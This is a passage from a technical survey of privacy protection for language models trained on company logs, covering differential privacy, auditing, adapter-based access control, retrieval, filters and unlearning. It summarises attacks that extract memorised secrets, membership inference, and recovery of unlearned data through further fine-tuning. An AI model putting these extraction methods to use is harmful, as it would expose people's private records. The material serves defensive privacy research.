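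The privacy guarantee covers each sequence separately. Some documents appear up to seven times in Google's training mixture, and Sinha and colleagues count each copy as a separate unit. By the group privacy formula, a short document with seven copies has an ε of up to 14.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* why more computing power doesn't easily close the gap between private and ordinary training. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise, and used the results to predict how best to spend a given amount of computing power. With 10²² calculations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. If 100 million people contribute data and ε = 1, extra computing power helps little beyond about 10²⁰ calculations, and only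 more data or a larger ε makes much difference.

To train a private model with a billion weights efficiently, McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting data from a billion people and setting ε at about 10. Companies have far fewer employees than that, so the realistic option is to fine-tune an existing model.

The noise added during VaultGemma's pretraining would not protect company logs used to fine-tune it later. This is why Kapelinski and Kreutz's canaries were about as exposed in VaultGemma as in Gemma. Fine-tuning with differential privacy also does not remove anything the original model memorised in pretraining.

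### Fine-tuning with differential privacy

Private fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write, so it needs much less data. But the noise can still stop the model from learning new facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including articles on AI and science written after its pretraining data was collected. They then asked it to write articles on those subjects, and a program checked each claim against the real article:

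| Share of claims that were correct | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, private training removed all of the improvement on AI articles and about two thirds of it on science articles. The privately trained models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one, even though they made more false claims. A company that checks only perplexity could therefore miss the increase in false claims.

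In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times in each pass, and at ε = 13 or less, it learned none.

A security model can have the same problem with useful facts, such as which server holds the payroll. DP-SGD doesn't distinguish that fact from a password. If it protects single log lines, the model may learn either one when it appears in thousands of lines but not when it appears in only a few. Companies therefore still need to remove known passwords before training with DP-SGD.

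### Memory and software

DP-SGD also needs more memory, because it has to clip each record's gradient separately. A gradient for a billion weights takes about 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number, so storing 64 of them at once would take about 256 gigabytes. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train about a million weights on a model of that size, which would reduce the 64 gradients to about 256 megabytes. Processing a large batch in small groups also saves memory but takes longer.

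A differentially private model can also need more training to match the quality of an ordinary one. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with a billion weights on Enron emails. With clipping and very little noise, the model needed about five passes over the data to reach the same loss as ordinary training.

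The training software has to draw each batch at random for the standard ε calculation to apply. Ordinary training programs instead shuffle the records and go through them in order. Random sampling produces batches of varying size, which slows training on hardware built for fixed sizes. VaultGemma's developers solved this by padding small batches and trimming large ones, and padding made up less than 2% of each batch.

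A company that relies on a commercial model may not be able to fine-tune it with differential privacy. Marek and colleagues point out that the interfaces to closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini don't offer this. The company would have to train an open model itself.

### Private synthetic data

A company can train a generator with differential privacy and share only the text or traffic it produces. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the output has the same guarantee as the generator, however much of it the company releases.

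Differentially private training can work well when the task depends on general patterns. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Yelp reviews and trained classifiers on the reviews they generated. With the largest model, private training made almost no difference to the classifier's accuracy. Without differential privacy, the models reproduced planted canaries 80% of the time. Reviews are an easy case because their general wording reveals whether a customer was happy, whereas a security alert may depend on one unusual command.

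For network traffic, adding noise to a few summary tables can work better than adding it throughout a neural network's training. *NetDPSyn* first groups similar values, for example by merging rare IP addresses into blocks of four. It then chooses pairs of closely related columns, such as port and attack type, and counts how often each combination occurs. It adds Gaussian noise to the counts, corrects impossible results (such as a flow with more packets than bytes), and generates records that match the tables. One flow changes each count by at most 1, so the noise hardly affects combinations that occur thousands of times.

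The researchers tested NetDPSyn at ε = 2 on a dataset with ten types of traffic. A decision tree, a simple classifier, was 98.7% accurate when trained on real flows, 88.9% when trained on NetDPSyn's flows and 23.5% when trained on flows from NetShare trained using DP-SGD. Results on two other datasets were also high but less informative. In one, labelling every flow harmless would have been 99.7% accurate.

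NetDPSyn was less successful with packets. Rankings of several anomaly detection methods by their results on real and synthetic packets had a correlation of only 0.26 on one dataset and −0.48 on another. The system also represents timing only roughly, omits packet contents and has been tested on at most 15 columns. Its privacy guarantee covers only single flows or packets, but it is proven. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* tested noise without such a proof on selected packet headers, and the addresses remained exposed.

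Synthetic data generated without differential privacy can leak more than it appears to. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights on Enron emails and canaries, without differential privacy, and had it write 100,000 new emails. They then trained a second model only on those emails. The second model gave higher probabilities to canaries from the original training data than to similar ones that were never in it, and could complete some of the training canaries. An attacker with the original model would still have learned far more.

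### Auditing the guarantee

An audit attacks a model and compares the measured leakage with the stated ε. The tester plants some canaries, holds back others of the same kind, and runs a membership inference attack on both groups. The definition requires that the true-positive rate be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. Turning this around gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

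If an attack detects 75% of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 25% of those left out of training, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. A company that claimed ε = 0.5 for that model would have made a mistake in its software or privacy accounting.

An audit can disprove a stated ε but can't prove it, because a better attack might show that the true value is higher. Audits also need many canaries to establish a high lower bound on ε. If an attack wrongly flags none of 100 held-back canaries, its real false-positive rate could still be about 3%, so even a perfect attack would establish only that ε is at least about 3.5. With 3,000 canaries in each group, the lower bound would be about 6.9. *SnapAudit* (2025) accounts for this uncertainty with cautious estimates of the attack's error rates.

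The choice of canary also affects how much leakage an audit detects. Mitchell and colleagues used a language model to write imaginary energy-company emails, at a high temperature to make them unusual. They planted each email once in the training data and trained with too little noise to give a meaningful formal guarantee. Leakage measured with these canaries exceeded a 75% true-positive rate at a 25% false-positive rate, while random tokens, real emails and other standard canaries all stayed below that level. An auditor who used only the standard canaries could have wrongly approved the model. In tests on image models, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) also found that better canaries raised the measured lower limit on privacy loss several times over, though less consistently at ε = 1.

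Strong and weak attacks can give very different impressions of the same model. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with a billion weights on Enron emails. Their stronger attack used a second model, trained in the same way on other emails from the collection, while the weaker one used only the original Pythia model for comparison:

| Membership inference (AUC) | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
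|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, stronger attack | 100% | 73% | 52% |
| LoRA, weaker attack | 97% | 55% | 51% |
| Full fine-tuning, stronger attack | 100% | 91% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning, weaker attack | 98% | 59% | 50% |

After full fine-tuning with ε = 0.1, the stronger attack scored an AUC of 66%, which is higher than differential privacy should allow. With a negligible δ, the definition limits the AUC to about 52.5% for a fair test on randomly chosen records. The members and non-members may have differed in some way besides membership, the researchers may have overestimated the attack by reporting its best settings, or the training may have had a fault. The same problem could have inflated the 91% at ε = 8. The LoRA results stay within the limit and are better evidence.

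### Does a large ε protect anything?

At ε = 8, differential privacy formally guarantees almost no protection against membership inference, yet models trained at this setting often resist known attacks. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, attribute this to practical attackers knowing less than the definition allows for. The definition covers an attacker who knows every training record except one, even for the dataset that is hardest to protect. Lowy and colleagues instead assume that the attacker knows only a pool of records, half of which the company chose at random for training.

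For one simple private algorithm and certain datasets, this made the effective ε 75 times smaller. An ε of 7.5 became 0.1, so an attacker with a 50% chance of guessing correctly could raise it to at most 52.5%. But the analysis covers two basic algorithms, not language model training. In simulations, the improvement also shrank as the data became more varied, because outliers are easier to recognise. Secrets in company records are often outliers.

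A large ε protects better against reconstructing a secret from nothing than against membership inference. If a random secret has N possible values and appears in only one record, an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try is at most e^ε / N, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, that limit is about 30% for a four-digit door code but only 0.0003% for a nine-digit number. McKenna and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with ε above 1,000 was effective against reconstruction, although such a value gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference. The formal limit weakens quickly when a secret is repeated. If the nine-digit number appears in ten records, an ε of 2 for each record allows up to a 49% chance of a correct guess.

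*Stolen Memories* (2019) tested its own attack on privately trained models and warned against taking the practical benefits of a large ε for granted. The LoRA results on Enron support that warning, since at ε = 8 the weaker attack did little better than chance while the stronger one reached 73%. An employee who already has most of an email thread, or a customer with a redacted copy of the logs, may also know far more about the training data than the attacker Lowy and colleagues describe.

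## Can access control, filters or unlearning contain what a model has memorised?

A log store can check whether a user may read each record, but a model trained on those logs answers everyone from the same weights. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Permissioned LLMs* that a company's access rules can break down completely when a model fine-tuned on separately protected records serves people with different permissions. The company can restrict who uses the model, limit what it returns, keep some records out of its weights, or try to remove what it has learned. Most of these measures work only against people who have to use the company's own interface:

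| Measure | Employee who can only send queries | Customer with an adapter, or thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only users cleared for all the training data | stops those without clearance | no effect |
| Train a separate adapter for each clearance | stops access to records above the employee's clearance | exposes only the adapters they hold |
| Withhold log-probabilities | makes it harder to rank candidates | no effect |
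| Limit and log queries | slows extraction and may reveal it | no effect |
| Keep the weights on site | no effect | a thief has to break in first |
| Retrieve records instead of training on them | stops access to documents the employee may not read | the weights contain none of the records |
| Train jointly without pooling records | no effect | no effect on the finished model |
| Filter the output | blocks values the filter recognises | no effect |
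| Unlearn records | hides them from some questions | may leave them recoverable |

### Matching the model to the user's clearance

The simplest access rule is to let only people cleared to read all the training records use the model. If a company trained a model on the personnel department's mail, only that department could query it. This keeps curious colleagues elsewhere from extracting the mail, but it also means that most staff couldn't use a model trained on many departments' records.

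Training a model only on data its user may see would guarantee security, as *SecureLLM* (2024) notes, but the number of models needed grows exponentially with the number of separately protected collections. Ten collections give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations of permissions. *No More, No Less* (2026) also rules out a separate model for each user as too expensive.

Adapters take much less compute. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that trains one or more LoRA adapters for each access category. When a user asks a question, software ranks the adapters by relevance and excludes any that the user isn't cleared for. The test used 21 websites as stand-ins for protected collections, and the models had to complete documents from them. With Llama 2, the perplexity was 2.4 when the user had access to the relevant adapter and 15.2 when they did not.

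The researchers didn't attempt extraction, but the protection doesn't depend on such a test, because an adapter that the software never loads can't affect the answer. However, the adapters combined poorly. Applying the two most relevant adapters instead of one raised Llama 2's perplexity from 2.4 to 19.5, so an analyst whose question spans two collections might get a poor answer.

This guarantee covers collections of records, not the facts in them. If colleagues in sales have quoted Hanna Bakker's email signature, an adapter trained on the sales team's mail could reveal her phone number to people who aren't allowed to read her mailbox. *DOMBA* (2024) reduces the risk from secrets that appear in only one part of the data. It trains two models on data from different access levels and combines their predictions so that the result stays close to the lower probability. Suppose one model gives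 the next piece of a password a probability of 0.9 and the other, which never trained on it, gives 0.001. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, at 0.002, whereas an ordinary average is 0.45. The combined model could still reveal a password that appears in both models' training data.

In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) use a secret key at the start of the prompt to select an adapter trained on the original text. Without the key, the system uses an adapter trained on scrubbed text. They tested a Llama model with a billion weights on Enron emails, using the model's probabilities to choose a name from a list of candidates. They chose the right name 40.6% of the time with the key and 11.3% without it.

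The system doesn't address misuse by people with a valid key, which Shaaban and Elmahallawy exclude from their study. It also wouldn't stop someone who copies the adapter trained on the original text, because they could load it without a key.

Incident-response teams could train a separate adapter on each customer's scans, so that customers could extract only their own records. But no adapter would learn from flaws found on other customers' networks.

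### Limiting what the interface returns

Without log-probabilities, an employee can't directly score all 256 candidates for the last part of a server's IP address, but they can still estimate the larger probabilities by asking repeatedly. If the model gives the right number a 30% chance, it will appear in about 30 of 100 randomly sampled answers, give or take five. Zhao and colleagues showed, using keys in fine-tuning data, that text output alone can be enough to recover secrets.

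Withholding log-probabilities helps more with some models than with others. Shaaban and Elmahallawy fine-tuned Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) on court cases and found none of the training data's personal details in the text it generated. But when they could read the model's probabilities and had 50 candidate names for a gap in the text, they picked the right one 65.8% of the time. A company that examined only the generated text might wrongly conclude that such an adapter was safe to send to customers.

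Query limits slow an attacker. In another test by Shaaban and Elmahallawy, an attacker with the key recovered 3 identifiers after generating 500 passages and 46 after generating 15,000. Without the key, the number never exceeded 3. With a limit of 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 3,000 attempts would take a month. Several employees working together, or one with several accounts, would need less time.

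Query logs can help a security team notice hundreds of prompts that differ by one number. But if the logs store the model's answers, they will contain any secrets it revealed. *SerenAI* (2026) recommends minimising raw personal data in logs, encrypting the logs and limiting how long they are kept.

Keeping the weights on site prevents an outsider from testing millions of passwords offline, unless they break in or an insider copies the files. *SerenAI* warns that confidentiality can still fail through backups, errors in access control or memorisation. A company loses the protection of on-site storage if it sends an adapter to customers. It could instead run the model itself and let customers send queries, which would give them no more access than an employee has.

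### Retrieval instead of training

With retrieval-augmented generation, a company's records stay in a document store, so software can check permissions for each document before the model receives any of it. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two common ways to do this. One attaches permissions to each document and filters the search results, and the other keeps a separate search index for each group of users.

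These checks work best as fixed rules. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), enforcing permissions inside the database eliminates leakage between customers during retrieval. Filters that infer what a user should see are less reliable. One AI-based filter had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter. Another's recall fell to 74% when users' questions didn't name the project.

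Retrieval without permission checks can leak as much as training does. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Enron emails in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*. Their system stored the embedding of each stretch of email text together with the word that came next. When the model generated text, the system found the most similar stretches and blended their next words with the model's own predictions:

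P(next word) = λ × P(from the datastore) + (1 − λ) × P(from the model)

The attacker could request completions and the perplexity of any text, and every query searched the whole datastore. The researchers counted phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses among the 1,000 top-ranked outputs of one attack, and close reconstructions of whole emails among the 5,000 top-ranked outputs of another:

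| System | Perplexity on other Enron emails | Identifiers recovered | Emails reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 30.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the emails | 20.6 | 28 | 620 |
| Public GPT-2 with the emails in a datastore | 18.4 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with the datastore | 16.1 | 54 | 656 |

The datastore leaked only seven more identifiers than the fine-tuned model, and web addresses account for five of those. Both leaked 11 phone numbers, and the datastore led to slightly fewer reconstructed emails. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that retrieval is riskier than training, but good evidence that it isn't automatically safer. The system tested also blends single words, whereas most current systems paste whole passages into the context. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites later studies of such systems, including commercial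 ones, in which the risk depended on how the system divided, ranked and inserted documents.

Removing the identifiers from both the datastore and the fine-tuning data cut the number recovered to zero and raised perplexity only from 16.1 to between 16.4 and 16.8. But 16 to 23 identifiers still leaked when the datastore was clean and a model fine-tuned on the original emails processed the prompts. A company that moves from training to retrieval therefore also has to stop using the model it fine-tuned on the original data.

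The document store needs its own protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that early releases of several vector databases didn't require users to log in. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* explains that permission checks on single documents can also miss a secret that is revealed only when several are combined. For instance, a model could infer Hanna's hospital visit from a staff rota and a parking claim, neither of which mentions her health.

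### Does retrieval suppress what a model has memorised?

Adding a harmless document store can make a model reveal less of its own training data, at least in a single exchange. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which retrieving Wikipedia text reduced the number of extracted email addresses from 245 to 2. Successes fell less, from 213 to 70, for a second attack that used the openings of real emails.

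Khaderi and colleagues tested whether this protection lasts through a conversation. They ran ten-turn conversations with GPT-J and two Pythia models, all trained on Enron emails. The retrieved text came from Wikipedia and contained none of the Enron contact details. The researchers also ignored any address already in the model's input, which excluded 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks in their main experiment.

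Retrieval reduced leakage by 74% to 83% when the system cleared the conversation history before each turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the whole history. Keeping only the previous turn led to about as much leakage as keeping the whole history. An auditor who tests only single questions, without follow-up turns, could therefore badly underestimate what a chat assistant reveals.

Random passages of the same length produced most of the reduction when the history was cleared, and roughly half or more of it when the history was kept. Much of the benefit therefore came from adding text rather than from the text's relevance. Adding passages doesn't remove anything from the weights, so an attacker with a copy of the model can run it without retrieval.

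### Federated learning

In federated learning, each organisation keeps its own raw records, so there is no central collection of them for an attacker to break into. But the server still receives updates calculated from those records, and gradient inversion can sometimes recover the original text from the updates.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading any single organisation's update. The participants encrypt their updates in such a way that the server can decrypt only the total. This works poorly with few participants. If two organisations contribute equally, the new weights are the average of theirs:

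new weights = (A's weights + B's weights) / 2

Organisation A knows its own weights and receives the new ones, so it can calculate B's exactly. With more participants, A can calculate only the others' combined contribution, unless several participants share what they know.

In federated learning, the finished model is a further risk because every participant usually has a copy. If the model memorised a password from one company's logs, another participant could use full access to the weights to search for it, or compare versions from successive training rounds. Federated learning controls where the raw records are stored, but limiting what the shared model retains requires differential privacy or redacting the records before training.

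### Output filters

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user receives it. Some filters block text that exactly matches the training data. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2023 that even blocking every exact match gives a false sense of privacy, because a model can still reveal memorised text with small changes, such as different capitalisation.

Filters that look for exact matches with training data work poorly for short secrets. A filter that blocks only runs of 50 matching tokens will let a five-token password through. If it blocks runs of five, it will also block many ordinary log phrases. A company could instead compare answers with a list of known passwords, but the filter would miss any that aren't on the list, and the list would be a target for attackers.

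Redaction filters search the model's answer for anything that looks like an identifier. They miss many of the values that programs for scrubbing training data also miss, and even CTIGuardian let some software versions through.

An answer can also reveal information about a secret without containing it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model refused to reveal secrets in its context, its harmless-looking answers carried some information about their values. An attacking model trained to exploit this recovered full social security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study didn't test memorised secrets, but if they leaked in the same way, a filter that looks for complete identifiers would miss them.

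### Unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. The standard for comparison is a model trained from scratch without them. Retraining from scratch removes the records' influence completely, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model. If the records affected only one adapter, retraining takes much less. In Fleshman and colleagues' system, deleting a document means retraining less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model contains.

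Most research is on quicker methods that adjust the existing weights. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the unwanted records, but this can damage the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is more stable. It penalises the unwanted answers by comparing the model with a fixed reference copy.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested four such methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* They fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it unlearn two of them. A standard score called forget quality measures how closely the result resembles a model that never trained on those two, with 1 as the best score. The researchers then had another language model write and revise questions designed to recover the facts:

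| Method | Forget quality | Answers judged to leak a fact |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO) | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers) | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU (which alters the model's internal representations) | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The method with almost perfect forget quality still seemed to leak in three quarters of the tests, but these leakage rates may be too high. A language model judged the answers, and it agreed with a human on only seven of ten examples. In two of the other three, it counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Some facts were also easy to guess, such as that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The study compared the leakage rates with those of the model before unlearning. A comparison with a model that had never trained on the two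 authors would have shown how many answers were guesses.

Other studies found that unlearned facts can remain recoverable. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), an unlearned model gave nonsensical answers when asked for postcodes, so it appeared to have forgotten them all. The researchers still recovered 97% of the postcodes from the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), five unlearning methods usually left facts easier to recover through indirect questions, which require several steps of reasoning, than through direct ones.

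The evidence on other languages is mixed. Gupta and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 2.95% of the answers. They measured leaks by word overlap rather than with the judge, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found that forgetting varied substantially with the language and script of the question. A multinational company should therefore test an unlearned model in every language its staff use.

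### Recovery through further fine-tuning

A model can stop giving out a private fact simply because it has since trained on other text, but later fine-tuning can make the fact accessible again. The 2024 study Janus showed this by fine-tuning models on genuine private records, which helped recover other personal details the models had learned earlier.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sleeping Secrets* that an attacker may not need genuine records to restore a model's recall of memorised data. They trained six models, with roughly 0.1 to 4 billion weights, on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus. Further training on Wikipedia text reduced how many addresses the models could recall. Fine-tuning the models on examples they had generated themselves then raised recall of 100 target addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points.

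The controls, most of them on GPT-2 Medium, help to explain why:

| Condition | Recovered before fine-tuning | Recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 42% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning examples about other people only | 42% | 57.3% |
| Model that never trained on the target addresses | 13% | 13% |
| Names paired with random addresses | 1% | 1% |
| After moderate NPO unlearning | 71% | 71.3% |
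| After strong NPO unlearning | 32% | 32% |

The third row is the strongest evidence that the model had retained something from its earlier training, because the same adapters that raised recovery to 63% did not improve recovery in a model that had never trained on the targets. In the second row, none of the generated examples contained a correct target address, so the model wasn't just relearning the answers from them.

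In the main experiment, Li and colleagues derived each name from its email address, so the two were closely related. When they used random strings as addresses instead, fine-tuning recovered nothing extra. The method therefore seems to depend on patterns in the data, and may not work on a password like Tulip-7719. An attacker who had real private records could recover more. With 50 of them, recovery reached 66.3% for GPT-2 Medium and 69.7% for OPT-1.3B. Generated examples had achieved only 30% on OPT-1.3B.

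Fine-tuning after NPO recovered almost no additional addresses, but this is limited reassurance because the unlearned models still output 71% and 32% of the addresses without fine-tuning. The test also covered only one model and one unlearning method.

This attack requires the ability to fine-tune the model and read its probabilities, so a customer who can train an adapter or someone who has stolen the weights could carry it out, but an employee who only has a chat window could not. If the model has memorised a password, the company can make it useless by changing it. A hospital visit can't be changed, so the company would have to retrain the model on data that excludes every record of the visit. Anyone who kept a copy of the old model could still attack that copy.
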